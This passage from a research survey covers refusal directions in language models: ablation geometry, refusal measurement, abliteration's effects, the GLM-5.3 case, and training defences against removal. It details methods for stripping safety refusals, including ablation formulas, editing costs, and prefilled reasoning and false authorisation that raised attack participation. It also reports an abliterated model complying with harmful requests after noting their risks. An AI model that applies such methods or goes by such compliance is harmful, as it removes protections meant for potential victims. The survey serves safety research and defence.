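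The finding that orthogonal (perpendicular) directions control refusal is strong evidence against the strict one-direction account. It doesn't show that each direction controls a separate mechanism, because orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent. Let $\mathbf{p}$ point along the first entry of a toy two-entry stream and $\mathbf{q}$ along the second. Ablating $\mathbf{q}$ changes the activation (3, 2) to (3, 0), which leaves the component along $\mathbf{p}$ at 3. But if the next layer adds the second entry to the first, the intact stream becomes (5, 2) while the ablated one stays at (3, 0), so ablating $\mathbf{q}$ has made the component along $\mathbf{p}$ 3 instead of 5.

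Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. So they proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which uses cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths: 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions are independent if, at every layer $l$,

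$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{p}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mathbf{q}}, \mathbf{p}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{q}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{q}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mathbf{q}}$ is the activation when the researchers ablate $\mathbf{q}$ throughout the model. The toy directions fail this test.

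Several directions came close to passing the test and controlled refusal far better than random vectors, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not bring the same improvement, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the process that produces refusals.

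There are two reasons for caution. The search used target answers that the researchers had generated with the original difference in means, and they acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The model may also never use these directions in practice. To check, the researchers trained strings of text to weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The strings did weaken it, which shows that text can affect the direction, and 36% of the requests succeeded. But the strings were also trained to produce compliant answers, so the 36% can't be attributed entirely to weakening that direction.

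### A bundle of similar directions

Piras and colleagues object to requiring the directions to be perpendicular. If refusal has several closely related aspects, their directions will be similar, and a method that allows only perpendicular directions will discard some of them. They summarised the activations for harmful requests with 16 local averages instead of one overall average, and subtracted the average for harmless requests from each. Many of the resulting directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the ordinary difference in means.

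Piras and colleagues found that ablating several of these directions worked better than ablating one in all eight models they tested, but the size of the gain varied widely. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 81% with one direction to 88% with several in one Qwen model, from 15% to 88% in Llama 3 8B, and from 0% to 59% in Llama 2 7B. The 0% is odd because Arditi and colleagues had reported about 23% for Llama 2 7B with a single direction, a result Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce and could not. They also chose each combination of directions after trying many on separate requests, so some of the advantage may come from the search rather than the number of directions.

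In Llama 2 7B, ablating seven directions also cut the average distance of harmful requests' activations from their centre from 5.85 to 1.25, and the distance between the harmful and harmless centres from 8.82 to 2.18. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each ablated direction runs from the harmless centre to some part of the harmful cluster, so removing it was bound to bring the two closer together.

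Later removal methods are based on different assumptions about this geometry. Young sorts them into groups: some remove a single direction more carefully, some remove several, and others, instead of removing directions, adjust the weights until the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. Young argues against treating a comparison of these methods as a test of the theories behind them, because the methods also differ in their objectives and in how large a change they make. Young also points out that refusal may have many dimensions even if they don't all need to be removed.

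### Where zero lies

In the toy model from the previous section, ablation set the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) to zero, although harmless requests had averaged 2.2. Marshall and colleagues set the component to its harmless average instead. If $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ is the harmless average, the edited activation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\nu})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

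The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the third restores the harmless value. The result should behave like a harmless request when $\alpha = 0$ and like a harmful one when $\alpha = 1$. In the toy model, ablation turned (5, 2, 10) into (−1.6, 2, 1.2). Adding back $2.2\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is (1.32, 0, 1.76), gives (−0.28, 2, 2.96), whose component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 2.2.

The difference matters most in a model whose harmless activations lie far from zero along the refusal direction. Marshall and colleagues found a likely case in an RWKV model, which has a recurrent design instead of a transformer. After plain ablation, the model answered a harmful request with a jumble of numbers and fragments, while with the offset it complied fluently.

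The offset also made refusal easier to control in Llama 3 8B. If researchers only add a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$, the result depends on how much of the refusal signal the prompt already produces. The affine edit replaces that amount with a fixed value, so the model should respond alike to harmful and harmless prompts. It nearly did, but only when $\alpha$ was about −0.5 or 1.5, somewhat outside the intended range of 0 to 1. Plain ablation works well in many transformers, so the offset seems to matter a lot in some models and little in others, but it has no bearing on how many directions there are.

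### Different kinds of refusal

Besides refusing harmful requests, models decline to answer incomplete questions, to attempt tasks they can't do, or to talk as if they had a body. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including these and several concerned with safety. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

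Adding any of these directions to the activations nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers tested each on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, ten of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 88% for harmful prompts and at least 85% for benign ones. The exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which raised the rate for harmful prompts to only 65% in the Llama model and left it at 50% in the Qwen model. Joad and colleagues liken this to a single control knob. The test slightly favours that idea, because they had chosen the strength of the added directions to produce refusals at least 90% of the time, and any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly every prompt. Results at lower strengths followed the same pattern, though the non-safety directions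 took effect more gradually.

Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanising requests. On a pool of harmful prompts that the models had originally refused, directions for single kinds of refusal mostly did poorly. In Gemma, none overturned more than 14% of the refusals, and the safety direction overturned under 2%. The safety direction's result seems to conflict with the near-elimination of safety refusals, unless the pool contained few ordinary safety requests. A direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned 81% of the refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

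The mixture is still a single direction, and geometry may explain why it works so well. Suppose that each of the 11 directions is the sum of a shared part and an equally long individual part, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, much as in Gemma, and each is 45° from the shared part. Averaging all 11 preserves the shared part but shrinks the combined individual parts, so the result is only about 17° from the shared part.

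Joad and colleagues found signs that different kinds of refusal have a part in common. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. Some features appeared across many kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few, such as the features for legal disclaimers or for short replies like "I don't understand."

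Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. One dimension is enough to steer safety refusals, and several distinct directions do it about equally well. For refusals in general, however, even five dimensions together do not capture the full variation. The one-direction account therefore best fits the refusals that safety training produces, which are the ones people who edit models most want to remove.

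### Deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

A model asked for its hidden instructions could say "I can't share that", or it could introduce itself and change the subject. Neither answer reveals the instructions.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* studies this difference in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, and found that the directions for the two were about 75° apart. They then used a sparse autoencoder to switch off 250 features associated with each direction. Switching off the features for questions about the model cut the refusal rate on those questions from 100% to 35%, according to a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

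The results differed when a language model judged the same answers. Before the change, it classed 65% of the answers to questions about the tested model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining. Afterwards, it classed 40% as formal refusals, 50% as deflections and 10% as neither. Most of the drop in formal refusals was a shift to deflection, and the tested model disclosed little more than before.

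For harmful requests, by contrast, switching off their features at the same layer cut formal refusals from 100% to 70%, mostly replacing them with answers that neither refused nor deflected. Switching them off at a later layer more often led the model to replace refusals with impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so one answer changes it by five percentage points.

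The researchers also changed how the model worded its refusals without stopping it from refusing. They asked it questions about itself, which it already declined to answer, and added the direction for harmful requests to its activations. It still declined at least 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases about danger, illegality and harm rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced between 1.1 and 2.2. When asked for its safety guidelines, the unmodified model introduced itself as an AI assistant, while the altered model said it would not help anyone cause harm. The count also included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

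### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues' experiment about killing the lights, which separated harmfulness from refusal, also worked in reverse. When they asked a model whether a harmful request could cause harm, pushing activations against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from yes to no, while pushing them against the refusal direction did not. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction could still cause refusals, at rates of up to 94% in Llama 3 but far lower in the other two models. That would make sense if recognising harm normally leads to refusal, with a stronger link in some models than in others.

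If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it might recognise a dangerous question and still not refuse it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a possible case in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, although they measured only refusal, not whether the model recognised the danger. They took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a benchmark and also rewrote them as open questions, which a model answers in its own words. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. It chose the right letter about as often for questions it had mostly refused in open form as for those it had never refused.

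The drop in refusals came from the instruction to answer with a single letter, not from the list of options. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that it would begin with "I", the usual opening of its refusals, was about 0.5 even when the prompt listed the options. The single-letter instruction cut that to about 0.05. The activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11–0.12 for the open questions to below 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

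Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter in Llama, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had no effect. This small recovery didn't occur in Qwen3 8B. The effect of the instruction is much better supported, since it appeared in both models and with three wordings. It suggests that the refusal direction reflects how the model is about to respond as much as what the user has asked. It also means that a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge measures what a model knows, but reveals little about whether the model would refuse to share it.

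### How shallow refusal training is

People who call refusal training shallow often mean that it leaves a model's knowledge and its recognition of harm in place, and adds only a late step that turns recognition into refusal. There is good evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the internal signal for harmfulness. When they removed the few formatting tokens that normally follow a user's message, the refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and by about 15 percentage points or more in the other two models. Young reviews other work, which found that one common form of preference training left a model's ability to produce toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it, and that only about 3% of the weights were critical to safety.

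The evidence suggests that refusal is not shallow in the sense of being simple. Multiple perpendicular directions control it, different kinds of refusal have partly separate directions, and the features for a refusal's wording differ from those for the decision to refuse. But this complexity offers little protection, because intervening on one well-chosen direction still overturns most refusals in many models.

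None of these experiments shows that refusal training has to be shallow. They examined models trained with particular methods, and the training method affects how a model computes a refusal. Nearly all the evidence for multiple directions also comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models of 70 billion or more. Arditi and colleagues studied models of that size but tested only whether one direction was enough to control refusal, not whether there were others.

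## What changes after removal: refusals, compliance and ability

A model that no longer refuses a request for malware may write a working program, a broken one, or a page of generalities. All three lower its refusal rate by the same amount. To assess an edit, researchers also need to check whether the new answers are any good and whether the model has become worse at ordinary tasks.

### Detecting refusals

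The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did for their refusal score. Automated editing tools use the same method to compare trial edits. The method misses refusals that are worded unusually. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models. Keyword matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

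Keyword matching can also count compliant answers as refusals. A model may answer a harmful request at length and then add, "I cannot recommend following these instructions." Keyword matching would count this answer as a refusal because it contains the words "I cannot".

The main alternative is an automatic judge, a language model that reads the whole answer and classifies it. WildGuard is a common choice in research on refusal. To check a judge, researchers compare its labels with human ones, usually by calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement:

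$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each labelled answers at random but kept its own overall rate of refusal labels.

In the biosecurity study, people classed 94 of the 200 answers as refusals. The keyword list flagged 57, and 53 of those were correct. The two methods agreed on 155 answers, or 77.5%, but random labels at the same rates would agree on 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715, or about 51%. So κ is (0.775 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or about 0.54, only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, had a κ of 0.88.

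Young cites another comparison with human labels, in which keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81. Such scores depend heavily on which answers are sampled. Joad and colleagues measured 0.80 for keyword matching and 0.93 for WildGuard on answers to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. They included only answers on which their human annotators agreed, which left out the hardest cases. When they included every answer and settled disagreements by majority vote, WildGuard's raw agreement with the human labels fell from 96.3% to 89.5%.

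κ can be low even when raters mostly agree. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two people judged whether models' answers were coherent and agreed 85.2% of the time, but κ was only 0.24. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. The same problem arises when raters judge whether an edited model refused, if the model hardly ever refuses.

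Human labels are the usual standard, but people disagree too. The two annotators in the biosecurity study agreed on 90.5% of answers. Agreement was higher in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), where two people labelled answers from models before and after abliteration and agreed on 195 out of 200. But that study used only ten prompts, five of them harmless, and the annotators chose between two labels. Deciding whether an answer is a refusal is also much easier than deciding whether its instructions would work, which may take an expert.

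Automatic measures of refusal seem to be less reliable on edited models. Young used several methods to make 42 edited versions of ten models, and scored the models' answers with both WildGuard and a list of 33 refusal phrases. Agreement between the two measures (κ) fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. Over whole answers, keyword matching counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard, largely because of warnings late in long answers. Over the first 100 tokens, which is all that one popular editing tool checks, the two averages were almost equal, but the results for individual models still differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction.

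Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so it isn't clear which measure was more accurate. But a tool that keeps whichever edit produces the fewest refusal phrases may select a model whose phrasing has changed more than its behaviour.

### Detecting damage

Editing tools usually try to limit side effects by keeping the edited model's output close to the original's on harmless prompts. They compare the two models' probabilities for the first token of the answer, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

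$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the edited model's probability for the same token. $D$ is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the original gives two possible opening words a probability of 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, then $D$ = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09. Young accepted only edits with an average $D$ of 0.1 or less.

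This figure covers only one token, and an edited model can begin an answer as the original would but go wrong later. Young therefore also compared the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to every token in the original models' full answers to 350 harmless prompts. The average difference in log-probability ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 per token. At 0.279, the edited model typically gave each token about three-quarters of the probability that the original gave it.

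The full-answer measure was a much better guide to ability than first-token divergence. Across 56 edited models, the full-answer measure had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in test scores, compared with −0.03 for first-token divergence. Models that had moved further from the original on the full-answer measure tended to lose more ability. Among the 42 main edited models, the two largest losses were in models that had stayed within the limit on first-token divergence.

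Even a good measure of divergence doesn't show whether an edit damaged or improved the model. If the original wrongly refuses a harmless question and the edited model answers it, the two diverge. Young's measurements probably included such cases, because 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals did.

Young measured the models' ability with five tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. The average scores of the 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points, consistent with the small losses Arditi and colleagues had reported. But a model can lose more on one test than its average suggests. One edited version of OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, lost 13.2 points on a test of short programming problems.

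These tests consist of questions the original models would normally answer. They can show that an edited model still does school mathematics, but not how well it carries out tasks it used to refuse.

### Compliance without competence

Safety training makes it hard to measure a model's ability at sensitive tasks, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. Security professionals often encounter refusals, since a legitimate request to analyse a vulnerability can resemble a request to exploit one. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) studied whether removing refusals would improve models' performance on such tasks.

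One study tested three small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 authorised security tasks, 20 ordinary tasks and 10 requests for misuse. The security tasks included repairing vulnerable code and identifying the security-related changes in a patch. Ablating a single refusal direction raised the average security score from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the rate of unsafe compliance with the misuse requests from 0.10 to 0.47.

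The edit therefore removed a safeguard and produced hardly any benefit. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of authorised security work, which raised the security score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at only 0.13. Lack of skill had probably lowered the original scores more than refusal had, though some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the task format. Fine-tuning to suppress refusals, with ordinary examples mixed in to preserve general ability, raised unsafe compliance to 0.27.

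Ablating four directions together gave a security score of 0.51 with no rise in unsafe compliance. Isaac and Gervais treat this as evidence that the method of removal matters, and that researchers should report an edit's benefits alongside its risks. However, the sample is small. Three models were each given ten misuse requests, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.47 is from 3 unsafe answers out of 30 to 14. Isaac and Gervais don't claim that the results would carry over to the largest models.

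Other evidence suggests that an edit can't give a model an ability it never had. Young describes a study in which abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on model size. In another study, researchers trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and accuracy fell by up to 92%. Those jailbreaks used prompts rather than edits to the weights, but the result shows that a method of getting past refusals can itself make the answers worse.

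In Young's own experiment, a second classifier rated as harmful 75% of the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals. The rest were presumably evasive, irrelevant or too vague to be harmful. Across all 42 edited models, about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached Young's 512-token limit, so nobody knows whether the models would have fully answered the requests.

Edits can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with refusal. Young cites a study in which abliteration made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task it had never refused. Other behaviour remains when one might expect it to disappear. Models often keep adding disclaimers after abliteration, and in one case a bias that depended on the script a prompt was written in also remained. Researchers have found these effects one at a time, in different models, so there is no reliable list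 of what a given edit will change.

### Older and newer releases

Newer models should be harder to edit if their developers have been improving safety training. The creator of one editing method claimed that recent models were already harder to edit, and that methods based on a refusal direction increasingly failed on them. The creator's own method, which optimises the weights without using a refusal direction, was supposed to work better.

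Young tested both claims on five pairs of older and newer releases. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair consists of smaller Qwen models. Young applied three direction-based methods and the optimisation-based method to every model, and a fourth direction-based method to the small pair. For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried 100 edits. Of the edits within the divergence limit, Young kept the one that produced the fewest refusal phrases. Young then used WildGuard to classify the edited model's answers to 972 held-out harmful requests, 772 from four public benchmarks and 200 from Young's own collection of malicious-code requests. Residual refusal is the share of these requests that the edited model still refused.

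The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often. The third column averages the direction-based methods.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
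| OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more often than the older ones, so removal did not become uniformly harder. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model also refused more than the older one before editing, by about the same margin. The newer Mistral model refused more before editing too, but editing removed the difference.

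The two OLMo releases fit the developer's claim best. They refused almost equally often before editing, but after one of the direction-based methods, the older one refused 3.6% of the requests and the newer one 65.0%. After the optimisation-based method, the newer one refused only 10.8%. But in the larger Qwen pair, the optimisation-based method seemed to lose more of its effect from the older model to the newer one than the direction-based methods did.

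After direction-based removal, whether the newer or older Gemma model refused more depended on the test requests. The newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher on the malicious-code requests but 6.8 points lower on the public benchmarks.

Architecture also complicates the comparison, because the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each matrix's output before it enters the residual stream, which lets part of the refusal direction back in. When Young corrected one removal method for this, residual refusal fell in all four models, by 19.9 points in Gemma 4 31B. But that model's average score on the ability tests also fell by 21.4 points, and its score on one programming test fell by 53. The correction reduced residual refusal by only 7.5 points in the newer OLMo model, so the rescaling doesn't explain most of the gap between the two OLMo releases.

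The most serious limitation is that Young ran each search on the larger models only once. The searches begin with random trials, so a second run can end with a different edit. When Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair, residual refusal changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. With the optimisation-based method, the newer small model refused 14.2 points more than the older one in the first run, but the two refused equally often in the second.

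Young used these repeats to estimate, under two different statistical assumptions, how much the results for the larger models might vary by chance. In the table's last two columns, only the rise in OLMo after direction-based removal was distinguishable from chance variation under both assumptions. The estimate assumes that searches vary about as much on large models as on small ones, which nobody has checked.

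The results also do not show how much refusal a determined person could remove. Young tested eight edited models that other people had shared publicly, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. One public edit of Qwen 3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, against 14.0% for Young's best, and one of the newer OLMo refused 0.7%, against 10.8%. These edits differed more from the originals on the full-answer measure, but their average ability scores stayed within a point of the originals'. The 65.0% that looked like resistance in OLMo was mostly due to the limits of one method under one set of rules.

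### GLM-5.3

Isaac and Gervais removed refusals from models with little skill to expose. By contrast, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released in August 2026, can find flaws in software and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a computer). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model at Anthropic. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

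The researchers abliterated GLM-5.3 themselves. The original model refused more than 90% of harmful requests, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. ITmedia's Japanese news report, *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, says the edited model refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. The edited model matched the original on a test of scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some tests of hacking ability.

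The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and cost roughly $4,400. Vonk's blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) adds Anthropic's estimate that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* instead attributes the 2,200 GPU-hours to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. The article also gives refusal rates of 6% for the full model, about the average of the three benchmark results, and 14% for Flash.

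Fasano and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 would take part in simulated attacks, with 50 runs for each variant. It refused when they asked directly. It took part in 64% of runs when they presented the attack as an authorised security exercise, and in 92% when they wrote the start of its reasoning so that it had already decided to proceed. After abliteration, it took part in 100% of runs. Anthropic also published an example in which the abliterated model mentioned the risks of a request before carrying it out, which fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

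These percentages measure how often the model took part, not whether the attack would have worked. They also come from one kind of test, so the abliterated model could take part every time here and still refuse 12% of the requests on StrongREJECT.

Anthropic reports that the same techniques did not succeed against its own safeguarded Claude models. Two of the three require access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. As Vonk points out, its API doesn't let them write the beginning of the model's reasoning, and they don't have the weights to edit. Only the false claim of authorisation tested how well Claude itself refuses.

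Anthropic measured hacking ability separately. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into complete exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected security teams because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On an internal test of 100 tasks that required the model to take control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Both gaps could be due to chance. The previous version, GLM-5.2, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none of the 100 tasks.

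The researchers also worked with the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent a day examining a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, after 20 minutes of human work. This would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Experts chose the targets and supervised the work, so these sessions are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

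US government evaluators broadly agreed about GLM-5.3's ability, although they placed it about four months behind the best American models. The dispute is more about the implications. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious users, while acknowledging that it can also help defenders. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race as with safety. Anthropic's motive doesn't make its measurements wrong, and the drop in refusals is consistent with Young's tests of public edits. The report's comparison with Claude needs the most care, because Anthropic makes Claude and chose the tests.

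Tom's Hardware argues that the cost of running GLM-5.3 would put off most attackers. The weights alone take up 306 gigabytes of memory, and suitable hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Renting eight data-centre processors costs about $30 an hour. At the speed Tom's Hardware assumes, producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost more than $8,000, about twice what Anthropic spent on the edit. An attacker could avoid paying for the edit, because several developers had published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

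## Training and editing models so that refusal is harder to remove

A developer can't stop people from editing a downloaded model, but it can change the model before release so that the usual edits are less effective at removing refusals. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to do this since 2024. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers after someone has tried to remove its refusals. Most of the methods cut that rate sharply in the papers that introduced them, but the tests often covered only one or two kinds of removal. Later tests with other kinds have found much weaker protection.

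### Training with the refusal signal missing

Ordinary refusal training never shows a model what to do when its internal refusal signal is absent. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, added that situation to the training. Every four steps, they recalculated the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. For a random share $p$ of the harmful requests, they then ablated that direction while the model ran, and trained the model to refuse anyway. In simplified form, the loss is

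$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log P_{\text{abl}}(y_r \mid x_h) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log P(y_r \mid x_h) \;-\; \log P(y_a \mid x_b)$$

As before, $y_r$ is a refusal of the harmful request $x_h$, and $y_a$ is a helpful answer to the harmless request $x_b$. $P$ is the probability the model gives a response, and $P_{\text{abl}}$ is the same probability under ablation. The model can reduce the first term only by learning to refuse without the ablated direction. The last term keeps it helpful. After training, the model runs without ablation.

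This training reduced the success rate of run-time ablation from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B, from 86% to 21% on a Mistral model, and from 93% to 19% on a Gemma model. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left the rate on Llama at 51%, so the improvement came from training without the signal rather than from additional refusal examples. Yu and colleagues also tested four kinds of jailbreak prompt, but they did not test permanent weight edits or fine-tuning.

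Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the loss of the signal unpredictable. They calculated one refusal direction in advance. During training, they drew a random number $Q_l$ for each layer and $M_{l,t}$ for each token at that layer, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The activation then becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

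Ablation happens only where both numbers are 1, which is a quarter of the time at the preferred setting of $p = 0.5$. The model has to learn to rebuild a refusal wherever ablation happens. Some training examples also began with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model would learn to stop partway through such an answer.

On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%, although another table in the same paper gives 3.3% for what looks like the same setup. On Llama 2 7B, the rate fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. More ablation during training also increased over-refusal. The model refused 20% of harmless test prompts with no ablation, 28.5% at $p = 0.5$, and 49.5% at $p = 1$. When Xie and colleagues recalculated the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, ablation still succeeded 76% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier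 paper. They did not test fine-tuning either.

Both methods simulate run-time ablation during training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulated the permanent weight edit instead. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 93% to 49% on a small Gemma model, which also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. These results look worse than the others partly because the test was harsher, counting a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited copies of the model answered it.

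### Longer and more varied refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, making it easy to remove by editing the model. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains why. They mixed these refusals with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned three small models on the result.

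Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points. It lowered the fine-tuned models' rates by 3 to 9 points, leaving all three above 90%. The edit also did more damage than usual. Only 89% of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers remained coherent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities, which would deter an attacker who wants a useful model. But the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so some incoherent answers may have counted as refusals.

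*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation of why wording matters. In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the refusal direction came largely from the part of training that teaches the first token of a refusal. If nearly every refusal opens in the same way, training keeps pushing the activations in the same few directions. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions, and ablation then removed less of the refusal behaviour. Varying the openings would take a developer very little effort, but the evidence comes from one small model. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried only edits that remove a single direction, and a defence that spreads refusal over many directions most needs testing against edits that remove several.

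### Spoiling the attacker's estimate

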